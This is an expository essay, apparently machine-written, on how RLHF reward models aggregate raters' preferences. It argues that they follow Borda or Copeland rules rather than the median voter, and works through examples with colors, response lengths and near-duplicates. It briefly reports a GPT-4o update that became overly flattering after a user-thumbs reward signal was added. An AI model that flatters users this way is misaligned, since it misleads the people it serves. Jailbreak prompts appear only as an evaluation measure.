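# Does pooling many raters' preferences pull trained models toward median-voter outputs?

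## How do many raters' judgments train one model, and what would "median" mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgments of its output. A company first trains the model to continue text, mostly from the internet, and usually fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. The resulting base model can answer questions, but many of its responses are rambling, unhelpful or harmful. People then compare pairs of responses, and the company trains a second model to predict their choices and tunes the first toward responses that the second scores highly.

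Raters, the people who make the comparisons, disagree. Some want short answers and others want thorough ones, and some miss mistakes that others catch. The method still gives each response a single score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats this step as a collective decision, which makes it a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into one choice. A famous result in that field is that when people differ along a single scale, majority rule selects what the person in the middle wants. If RLHF worked the same way, a tuned model would give the responses its median rater likes best.

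### From one comparison to a tuned model

Suppose a user asks how a heat pump works. The base model produces two responses, one of 80 words and one of 600, and a rater picks the short one. The company stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response as an entry in a dataset. A second rater may see the same pair and pick the long one, which is stored as another entry. In the standard form that Halpern and colleagues set out, an entry doesn't record who the rater was, so the method treats raters as interchangeable.

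The responses that raters compare come from a distribution called the candidate pool. They are usually sampled from a language model, though Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that people write some of them. Each rater sees only a few responses, only a few raters see any given response, and together the raters cover very little of what a model could produce. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast this with an election, where theorists often assume that every voter ranks every candidate on a fixed list.

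The next step is to fit the reward model, typically a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B, and it depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimizing the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over all entries. Each term is large when the rejected response has the higher score.

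If ten raters compare the two heat-pump responses and seven prefer the short one, the best fit for that pair alone is a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, because the formula then gives 70%. The gap reflects how many raters chose each response but not how much they cared, so it would be the same whether the other three found the short response useless or hardly minded it.

In practice, a single reward model has to score every response to every prompt, rather than fit each pair separately. Halpern and colleagues list three ways it must generalize: to responses that nobody rated, to prompts that weren't in the dataset, and from a small sample of raters to the whole population of users.

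Finally the company tunes the language model against the reward model. In the notation of the same survey, the tuned model π should maximize

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where x is a prompt, y is a response that π gives to it, and π_base is the base model. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the base model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over the tuned model's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the tuned model is than the base model to give that response. It is zero when the two models behave identically. Without the penalty, tuning would push the model toward whatever odd text happened to get the highest score. A larger β means a weaker penalty; many papers use the letter for the penalty's weight itself, which reverses the direction.

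If the tuned model can take any form, the exact solution to this problem makes the probability of a response proportional to π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)). If the base model was equally likely to give either response in the heat-pump pair, then with β = 1 the tuned model gives the short one in a ratio of 7 to 3, which matches the raters. With β = 5, the ratio is about 69 to 1. A response that three raters in ten preferred can therefore become very rare, and how rare depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the raters. Direct preference optimization, a common shortcut, tunes the model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, but is designed to reach the same solution.

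### The median rater on a line

A median requires a scale, and political scientists get theirs from the spatial model of voting. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) traces this model to Duncan Black's work of the 1940s and 1950s. In the model, the alternatives are points in a space, and each voter has an ideal point, the alternative they like best. Anthony Downs made the idea famous in 1957 by arguing that two parties competing for a majority would converge on the center.

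Responses can be placed on an axis in the same way, for example by length. Suppose five raters' ideal lengths are 50, 80, 120, 300 and 900 words. The median is 120 words, with two raters on either side, while the average is 290. If the last rater's ideal length rose from 900 to 2,000 words, the average would rise to 510 and the median would stay at 120.

Preferences are single-peaked if each voter prefers the nearer of any two alternatives on the same side of their ideal point. Black's median voter theorem states that with single-peaked preferences on one axis and an odd number of voters, the median voter's ideal point beats every other alternative in a pairwise majority vote. An alternative that does this is called a Condorcet winner.

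The median voter and everyone further left prefer the median ideal point to any alternative on its right, because for each of them it is the nearer of two options on the same side. Together they are a majority, so the median point wins. The same argument, with left and right swapped, applies to alternatives on the left.

Among the five raters, a 120-word response beats a 290-word response by three votes to two, even though 290 is the average of what they want. If the raters also judge purely by distance, so that 20 words too many is as bad as 20 too few, Miller shows that the median rater's preference determines the result of every pairwise vote. An 80-word response would beat a 300-word one, for instance, because 80 is closer to 120. The other four raters' ideal points could change without changing which response wins, as long as the median stayed the same. With an even number of raters,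 every point between the two middle ideal points is unbeaten, so there is no Condorcet winner unless those two points coincide.

Each condition is open to doubt for language models. Responses usually differ in tone, technical level and caution as well as length, and with several such axes there is usually no point that is the median in every direction. Even on one axis, preferences can fail to be single-peaked. For example, a rater might want either a one-line answer or a full manual, and dislike anything in between. Dai and Fleisig's own model has no ideal points. It treats a rater's score for a text as a weighted sum of the text's features, so more of a good feature, such as detail, is always better. Majority rule is also doubtful, because fitting a reward model involves no series of pairwise majority votes. Under ideal conditions, the fitted model ranks responses by Borda score, which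 is the chance that a random rater prefers a response to a random member of the candidate pool.

### Different wants and mistaken judgments

Seven of ten raters chose the short explanation of a heat pump. This could happen if seven raters consistently prefer short explanations and three consistently prefer long ones. It could also happen if all ten want an explanation that a beginner can follow, and the short one is better for that purpose, but each rater has a 30% chance of misjudging it. The Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of 0.85 in both cases. Showing the same raters the pair several times would distinguish the two cases, but only if someone recorded which rater gave each answer.

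The first situation is a difference of taste and the second is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction. It uses "noise" for disagreement that comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, which better procedures can reduce, and "signal" for disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an everyday example of a difference of taste, in which one user prefers a detailed answer that another finds too wordy.

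Standard RLHF treats disagreement among raters as error. Conitzer and colleagues point out that its methods assume one true reward function, which people's choices reflect apart from noise. That assumption is reasonable for a question with a right answer but poor for many others. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on a decade of language research in which annotators often disagreed because the wording was ambiguous or their values differed.

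What "median" means depends on why raters disagree. If they differ in taste, the median rater's preference is in the middle of the range, and a model tuned to it gives other people something they like less, though nobody has made a mistake. If they disagree because some of them err, one response really is better, and "median" refers to the typical rater's skill. The model may end up no better than that rater, but it can also do better, since many people voting on a question of fact can be more accurate than one of them alone. Conitzer and colleagues connect this possibility with research on "epistemic democracy". But pooling does not remove mistakes that most raters share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two likely ones: longer answers look more helpful, and raters may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

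A single choice can reflect both taste and error. A rater may pick the 600-word response because they like detail and fail to notice that it describes the refrigerant cycle backwards.

Some choices may express neither. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. Removing the most inconsistent raters from two RLHF datasets flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Judgments of harm are probably a hard case, since the problem is common where values are at stake, and raters may well be steadier about heat pumps. Still, if dropping the least consistent raters can shift the median this much, its position depends partly on how a company cleans its data.

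### Who does the rating in 2025 and 2026

AI companies still use paid raters. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes partnerships with data work platforms, whose workers help through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, without giving the amount. Google (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also include human-preference data in the post-training material for Gemini. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data from vendors and from "experienced professionals" but does not name preference comparisons.

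Hiring professionals as raters is fairly recent. Earlier projects recruited raters through general marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former content marketer who found work through Mercor, a company that sells training data. On her first project, people wrote ideal answers and long lists of criteria for them. On her second, she graded real conversations on whether the chatbot followed instructions and used the right tone. Many of the conversations were apparently with users in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week.

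Users supply feedback too, mostly by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which rates one response without comparing it to another. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores each response in training on several weighted signals, including whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules of behavior, and whether users like it. An update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 added a signal from thumbs data, and the model became so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI attributed the flattery to this and other changes, which it said had together weakened the main signal. The weights are not public, so outsiders can't easily tell how much any group of raters counts.

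Some raters are AI models. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model reads a prompt, two responses and some written principles, and its probability of choosing each response becomes training data for the reward model. The reward model can then be fitted as it is with human raters, though people still have to agree on the principles. Written policy also guides training more directly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reinforcement learning teaches its models to reason, which lets them follow the company's guidelines.

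Much of the feedback for mathematics and code needs no rater, because a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. *Open Rubric System* (2026) credits such checks with large gains in capability and looks for a substitute in open-ended work such as writing. The substitute is often a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a method in which an AI judge assesses a response on each criterion and a formula combines the results into one reward. Companies can use these methods together, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points to recent technical reports that cover rubrics, model-based judgments and programmatic checks.

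Pooled human preference therefore matters most for writing, advice, explanation and conversation, where no program can test the result. It also has some role in technical work, because a correct proof or program can still be too long or badly explained. Rubrics reduce the number of direct comparisons, but somebody has to choose the criteria and weight them. Developers can also derive the rubrics from people's preferences, as *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does for long research reports. The raters' disagreements then affect the criteria themselves.

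## Which voting rule does a reward model follow?

Fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote, since it turns raters' choices into a ranking of responses. Under ideal conditions, this ranking is the one produced by the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival below it on each ballot. A response's Borda score expresses this count as a proportion, the probability that a random rater prefers that response to a random member of the candidate pool.

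### Why the scores follow Borda

Suppose that, for a single prompt, the company knows the exact share of raters, P(y over z), who prefer any response y to any other response z. Suppose also that the reward model can give each response any score without changing the others' scores, and that both responses in each pair come at random from the candidate pool.

Write σ(t) for 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that a share σ(r(y) − r(z)) of raters will prefer y to z. For one pair, the average training loss is

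−P(y over z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z over y) × log σ(r(z) − r(y))

At the best-fitting scores, a tiny change to any one of them leaves the total loss the same, so the derivative is zero. For this pair, the derivative with respect to r(y) simplifies to

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)

which is the predicted share minus the true share. The best score for y is the one at which these errors cancel out over all the opponents in the pool:

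average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z)

The right side is y's Borda score, with a comparison of y against itself counting as a tie. The left side is the win rate the reward model predicts for y, and it rises with r(y) because σ is increasing. Every response is compared against the same pool, so predicted win rate is the same function of reward for all of them. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

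The equation constrains only the average for each response. Predictions for particular pairs can be far off, as long as the errors balance.

This result is familiar in sports statistics, where Bradley-Terry ratings rank the players in a round-robin tournament by their number of wins. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All four assumed that the formula correctly described the players. Halpern and colleagues credit a 2009 paper by Lowell Bruce Anderson and others with the version closest to the one above.

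Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had. If every rater prefers one response to all the others, that response's best score is infinite and the equation has no solution. They fix this with a small penalty on large scores and prove that the ranking still follows Borda.

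### Five people and three colors

Borda winners are not always majority winners. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people who rank three colors by preference. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

Blue is the first choice of three people out of five and beats both red and green by three votes to two. But red gets five votes against green and two against blue, for a Borda count of 7. Blue gets three votes against each of the others, for a count of 6, and green has a count of 2. A reward model fitted to these preferences gives red the highest score.

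Solving the equations above, with blue's reward set to 0, gives rewards of about 0.31 for red and −1.24 for green. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when the true figure is 40%, and that 82% prefer red to green, when everyone does. Red's two errors are about 18 points each, in opposite directions, so they cancel out.

The colors also fit on a single axis, in the order blue, red, green. All five people have single-peaked preferences on this axis, and the median person's favorite is blue. So even when the median voter theorem applies, the highest reward can go to an option other than the median person's favorite. How far the winner can be from the median depends on both the candidate pool and the raters.

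Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the example on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from this population, fitted a reward model and tuned the language model against it. The tuned model answered "red" almost every time. When they removed green, which was nobody's favorite color, and repeated the process, the tuned model answered "blue" almost every time. The experiment used one prompt and one-word answers, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often such reversals happen in real training. A stronger penalty for drifting from the base model would have left some probability on the other colors.

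Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain from misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. If two of the three people who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, red's count would fall to 5 and blue would win with 6. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who want to change a chatbot's behavior might.

### Ranks in place of feelings

Suppose each rater has a utility for each response, which measures how much they like it. One natural way to combine the raters is to average their utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda score is also an average over raters, but of ranks instead of utilities. A rater's rank for a response is the share of the candidate pool that they like less than that response.

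Ranks understate strong preferences. If a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, a response two standard deviations above that rater's average beats about 98% of the responses in the pool, and one four standard deviations above beats nearly 100%. Doubling the distance above average therefore adds only about two percentage points.

A response that every rater puts one standard deviation above average has a Borda score of 84%. Suppose half the raters put a second response four standard deviations above average, and the other half put it one below. Its average utility is higher, at 1.5 standard deviations against 1, but its Borda score is only 58%. This is why Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. They also repeat the classic complaint that it gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social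 Choice* (2026) adds that the rule can select everyone's second choice over an option that a majority strongly prefers, as happens with the colors.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, using feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The chatbot could include information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and find this information a slight nuisance, so they each lose 1 unit of utility, while the other 20% each gain 10. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 units. But if raters only compare an answer that includes the information with one that omits it, 80% choose the one that omits it. The chatbot then learns to omit it, and would do so even if the low-income students each gained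 1,000 units.

With only two responses, a Borda count is a majority vote. A larger pool of responses can reveal some of the intensity of raters' preferences. In a hypothetical example, four in five students are high-income, and they prefer the answer with grant information to 45% of the pool and the answer without it to 50%. For low-income students, the figures are 95% and 30%. The Borda scores are then 55% with the information and 46% without, so the reward model scores the answer with the information higher, although the high-income majority would vote against it in a direct comparison.

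Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, regards this as a strength. Kenneth Arrow's independence condition requires a group's choice between two options not to depend on how people rank any third option. Maskin argues that this is too strict, because it prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly people feel. He proposes a looser condition and proves that the Borda count is the only voting rule that satisfies it along with several standard requirements. On this view, green had a legitimate role in the color example. Two people placed it between red and blue, which suggests that they cared more about that choice than the three who ranked blue and red next to each other.

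That inference is weaker for language models than for elections, because the number of candidate responses that fall between two others depends partly on what the model that generated them tends to write.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters' deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the reward model ranks responses by average utility, so ranks and utilities produce the same order. Ordinary carelessness might meet this condition if raters are about equally careless about everything. The two orders can differ when disagreement is concentrated on particular responses, as with the Pell Grant. More data would not help, because different sets of utilities can produce identical comparisons, so no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average utility.

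### Hidden context in experiments

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every rater's utility was a. From 0.8 upward, half the raters had a utility of 2a and the other half had zero, so the average was still a. If the reward model had tracked average utility, its rewards would have kept rising until a reached 1. By Borda score, an option just below 0.8 beats about 89% of the others, while one just above beats only about 45%. The fitted rewards closely matched the Borda scores.

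They then examined HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that Anthropic released in 2022. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which criterion the rater used.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained models that give each response a range of possible scores, described by a mean and a variance. Explained variance is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. The rest comes from the spread around each mean, which reflects hidden context. They also trained ordinary reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer.

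| Training data | Explained variance | Jailbreak prompts where the harmful answer scores higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling the two kinds of label left almost half of the variation unexplained. A second version of the method, which allowed the scores any distribution over a fixed set of values, gave lower figures but also showed a drop, from 0.63 and 0.53 for the separate labels to 0.41 for the pooled ones. Because the exact figures depend on the method, the drop after pooling is more informative than the figures themselves.

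The pooled reward model's choices also fell about halfway between those of the two specialized models, as it preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Because the second method estimates a range of scores, the researchers could also rank responses by a score near the bottom of that range. This cut the method's jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing its 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

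Raters split between two sets of instructions probably disagree more sharply than raters who all have the same instructions. The experiment shows that a single score can hide a large conflict, but not how large the conflict is in a typical dataset.

### Majority labels and single labels

Some companies collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects do this. This changes the voting rule because P(y over z) in the equation above becomes 1 if most raters prefer y and 0 if most prefer z. The right side is then the share of opponents that y beats by majority, which ranks responses by Copeland score.

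Blue now wins, because it beats two colors while red beats one and green none. A Condorcet winner has the highest possible Copeland score, so it always comes first. Xiao, Shi and colleagues prove this in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) and recommend majority labels for companies that can afford several raters per pair. If preferences are single-peaked on one axis and the median rater's favorite is among the candidates, this method gives that favorite the highest reward. The same five people's votes can thus produce a model that outputs "red" or "blue", depending on how the company processes them.

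Changing the loss function can have a similar effect. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces one loss that reproduces the Copeland rule and another for the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes.

Many companies pay for only one judgment per pair, since a second would double the cost. Xiao and colleagues argue that this helps explain why RLHF works well despite its theoretical flaws. If exactly one rater judges every pair, each recorded share is 0 or 1, as with majority labels. Ordinary training then gives the top score to a response that wins all its comparisons, if there is one. Xiao and colleagues call this result "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money.

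The guarantee covers the recorded labels, which may not match what most raters want. Suppose a randomly chosen person judges each pair of colors. Red always beats green, and blue has a 60% chance of winning each of its two comparisons. Blue wins both 36% of the time. Red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, so it comes first more often than blue, even though a majority prefers blue in each comparison. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three colors get the same score.

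If one person judges all the pairs for a prompt, the result is that person's ranking. OpenAI has done something close to this. Xiao and colleagues quote its researchers, who in 2022 asked each labeler to rank between four and nine responses. But a real reward model gives similar scores to similar responses, so one label on each of a thousand similar pairs may work much like a thousand labels on one pair. That would bring the result back toward Borda.

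When the majority's choices form a cycle, no set of scores can match them. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles are the only obstacle and that, if raters' rankings are sufficiently random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

### When responses can't have independent scores

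The Borda result assumes that the reward model can adjust each response's score independently. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. As a result, they can violate a basic requirement of voting rules, that a response every rater prefers to another should rank above it. Borda always meets this requirement.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear reward models, which score responses by a weighted sum of features. They construct a case in which two groups of raters compare six responses and agree on the ranking of only one pair. The fitted model reverses that ranking. The proof covers Bradley-Terry training and a broad family of similar methods. They also prove that no linear method based only on majority preferences can always respect unanimity, so switching to majority labels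 doesn't solve the problem.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows the cause with a simpler example. Suppose one rater, who cares a lot about accuracy and a little about detail, compares three explanations of a heat pump. The first is as accurate as the second and much more detailed. The rater also prefers the third to the second, because it is very slightly more accurate and only very slightly less detailed.

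In this example, the reward model has one weight for detail and one for accuracy, and their combined size is limited. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in detail, so putting weight on detail greatly reduces the loss. The differences in accuracy are so small that weight on accuracy barely reduces it. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on detail, which places the second explanation above the third. With several raters, no explicit limit is needed, because large weights increase the loss whenever raters disagree by giving the minority's choices very low probability.

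Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer, can fail in the same way. Their proofs establish that failures exist but don't show how common they are in the far larger networks that companies use. Complete agreement among many raters is also rare. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI, where one response could easily be both more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower score.

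They also find that linear reward models respect unanimity if the compared pairs differ equally often, and by the same amount, in every direction in feature space. Responses sampled from a language model are unlikely to meet this condition unless they are deliberately selected to do so, since they may vary a lot in length but very little in accuracy.

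## When is the top-scoring response the median rater's favourite?

When a reward model can score each response independently, it ranks the response with the highest Borda score first. If each rater has an ideal point, the location of that response among those points depends on how many axes the candidates differ along, as Feld and Grofman (1988) showed in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space*. If the candidates differ along one axis and extend far enough in both directions, the winner is the median rater's favorite. With two axes, the winner is the mean of the ideal points, and with more axes it moves further toward raters with unusual tastes.

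### Counting the better responses

A Borda count scores a response by how many others it beats, but in an unbounded space every response beats infinitely many. Feld and Grofman instead count the responses that each rater prefers to a given response, and call the total across raters its inverse Borda count. The response with the lowest total wins.

Suppose the candidates fill the space evenly and raters always prefer the response nearer to their ideal point. If a response is a distance d from a rater's ideal point, the rater likes everything within d of that point better. On a line, these better responses cover a segment of length 2d. In a plane they fill a disc of area πd², and in three dimensions a ball of volume (4/3)πd³. With n axes, the volume is a constant times dⁿ. The constant is the same for every rater, so the Borda winner is the response that minimizes

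d₁ⁿ + d₂ⁿ + … + dₘⁿ

where d₁ to dₘ are its distances from the ideal points of the m raters.

With one axis, the top-scoring response has the smallest total distance from the raters' favourites, which puts it at the median. Moving a response slightly left from any point right of the median brings it closer to more than half the raters' favourites and farther from the rest by the same amount, so the total falls. With two axes, the top-scoring response minimises the sum of the squared distances, which puts it at the mean.

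For example, suppose three raters disagree only about length. On a scale where 0 is a brief answer and 9 a long one, two of them want 0 and one wants 9. The candidates may also vary in tone, technical level and so on, but the raters all want the same thing on those axes. The winner has the tone and technical level they agree on, because any departure would increase all three distances. If its length is x, the sum is 2xⁿ + (9 − x)ⁿ. For n above 1, setting the derivative to zero gives 2xⁿ⁻¹ = (9 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, and therefore

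x = 9 / (1 + 2^(1/(n−1)))

| Axes along which candidates vary | Length of the top-scoring response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (the median) |
| 2 | 3 (the mean) |
| 3 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 4.33 |
| Limit as the number grows | 4.5 (the midpoint) |

Each rater's ideal point is the same in every row, and only the candidates change. Doubling a rater's distance from a response doubles the number of candidates that rater prefers to it when there is one axis, but multiplies that number by 4 with two axes and by 1,024 with ten. Distant raters therefore gain influence as axes are added. As the number of axes grows without bound, only the largest distance matters, and the winner approaches the center of the smallest ball that contains every ideal point.

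If 999 raters wanted 0 and one wanted 9, the top-scoring response would be at 0.009 in a plane but at 2.85 in ten dimensions. Real training is unlikely to give one rater in a thousand that much influence, because a language model's responses cluster around a few kinds of answer instead of filling a ten-dimensional space evenly. The number of candidates a rater prefers to a given response therefore probably grows much more slowly than the tenth power of that response's distance from the rater's favourite. The result depends on this exponent, which may be far lower than the number of features that vary.

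Just adding a second axis can produce a winner that most raters would vote against. With two axes, two of the three raters prefer a response at 0 to the winner at 3. The median, the mean and the midpoint coincide only in special cases, such as when every rater has a counterpart at the same distance on the opposite side of a common center. The center then wins for any number of axes. Preferences about length are probably skewed, since an answer can exceed someone's ideal length by thousands of words but can't fall short by more than that length.

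Feld and Grofman also prove that the winner is always in the Pareto set, the responses for which every alternative that is better for one rater is worse for another. With distance-based preferences, this set is the region enclosed by a string pulled tight around the raters' ideal points, so the winner is always a compromise among what raters want, though it may be nobody's favourite.

In a plane, the inverse Borda count rises with the square of the distance from the mean, at the same rate in every direction. The pooled ranking therefore matches that of one imaginary rater whose ideal point is the mean. A reward model trained on a divided group could appear to have learned one consistent person's taste, even if no actual rater wants anything close to the mean.

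That imaginary rater can be far from the center of the group under majority rule. One measure of this center is the middle of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line splitting the ideal points in half. Adding two raters on opposite sides of the center, one nearby and one very far away, barely changes the yolk but moves the mean toward the distant rater. Feld and Grofman cite earlier work arguing that the Copeland winner is almost always near the yolk's center. Training on majority labels ranks responses by Copeland score, so it should be less sensitive to a few distant raters.

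### How the candidate pool moves the winner

Even on a single axis, the median can have a lower Borda score than another response if the candidates don't extend well beyond the range of what raters want. Suppose four raters have an ideal point of 0, two of 10 and one of 16. More than half want 0, so 0 is the median and beats every other response by majority. A response's Borda score is higher when raters prefer fewer candidates to it. If candidates are spread evenly along the whole line, the stretches that raters prefer to 0 have a total length of 72, compared with 92 for 10, and 0 has the best Borda score. If candidates are spread evenly only from 0 to 16, the totals are 48 for 0 and 46 for 10, so 10 scores higher than the median.

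Now suppose that the candidates stop at 0 and 16, the limits of the raters' range. Each of the four raters at 0 used to prefer everything between −10 and 10 to a response at 10. Half of that segment is gone, which takes 40 off the total for 10. The cut also removes 6 for the rater at 16, leaving 46. The total for 0 falls only to 48, because most of the responses that the other three raters prefer to it are still available. The response at 10 now has the lower total and wins, although four of the seven raters want 0. Feld and Grofman's version puts the last rater at 15, but that produces an exact tie.

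Removing candidates from one area generally moves the winner away from it. Raters with ideal points nearby lose some influence because the comparisons in which they would have preferred those candidates are no longer made. Feld and Grofman prove that the winner stays the same as long as the pool still includes everything that any rater prefers to some other rater's ideal point. For the seven raters, a pool covering −16 to 32 is enough, which is three times the range of their ideal points. A narrower pool may change the winner.

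Response length often can't meet Feld and Grofman's condition, because no response has fewer than zero words. The earlier group of five raters had ideal lengths ranging from 50 to 900 words, with a median of 120. If the candidates are evenly spread from 0 to 2,000 words, a 300-word response has a Borda score of 79.0% and a 120-word response has 78.8%. The longer one wins narrowly because few candidates are shorter than it, so even the raters who want short answers prefer it to most of the others. If the candidates run only from 100 to 400 words, the 120-word response wins by 60% to 53%. The narrower pool reduces the influence of the rater who wants 900 words, who now prefers the longer response in every pair.

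Feld and Grofman conclude that people should use the Borda count only when the set of alternatives is unambiguous. They describe how someone can help one option against a rival by adding alternatives that the option beats by a much larger margin than the rival does. For a language model, the alternatives are whatever responses the company chooses to sample. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a company that collects too many long or controversial responses. It adds that if different groups of raters judge different pairs, a response's score depends partly on which group saw it. The set of alternatives changes again if the company repeats the process with responses from its newly tuned model.

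### Near-duplicates

A pool can also be uneven because it contains many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models tend to produce a few main kinds of response to any prompt, each worded in many ways. The number of versions reflects how the company sampled and filtered candidate responses, as well as what people like. Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones, and the Borda count is well known to be sensitive to them.

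In the color example, red wins the Borda count over blue, the majority's favorite, only because everyone prefers red to green. Red's lead depends on how much of the pool is green, and disappears if green's share falls below a fifth. Three extra copies of either blue or red would be enough to make blue win. Copies of red help blue because each one is another opponent that blue beats by three votes to two.

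In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a test for reward training: when a response almost identical to an existing one is added, the two should get almost the same reward, and no other reward should change much. They prove that standard reward training fails this test, and propose weighting each response by the share of the response space closer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

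Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with a square that has responses at three of its corners, weighted 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. After they add a near-copy of one of the 37.5% responses, the original and its copy together have 42% of the weight, and the other two responses have 34% and 24%. The rewards change correspondingly little. They prove that the weighted method passes the test as long as each rater's liking for responses changes gradually across the space.

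They also ran a small experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. With the original dataset, standard training gave the highest average reward to romance. When the researchers added near-duplicates, art came first. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards both times.

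Procaccia and colleagues built the example to demonstrate the problem, and say that ordinary answers to this prompt might not divide so sharply by topic. The example doesn't show how often near-duplicates change the outcome of real training. The method also requires representing text as points and setting a boundary for the space of possible responses. The researchers got similar results with several boundaries, but Halpern and colleagues note that the weights still depend on how someone decides which responses count as close.

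The weighting does not restore the median either. When the candidates are already evenly spread, it gives the same result as standard training. Otherwise, it approximates the result standard training would give if every point in the space were a candidate, which is close to the setting of Feld and Grofman's theorem. The text representations in the Paris experiment have many dimensions. If the space extends far enough beyond the raters' ideal points, weighting could therefore increase the influence of raters with unusual tastes, while making the result less dependent on chance in sampling.

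### When raters' choices are noisy

So far, raters have always chosen the response nearer to their ideal point. Real raters are less consistent, especially when two responses are about equally good. One way to model this is to let the probability that a rater prefers x to z be

σ(k × (u(x) − u(z)))

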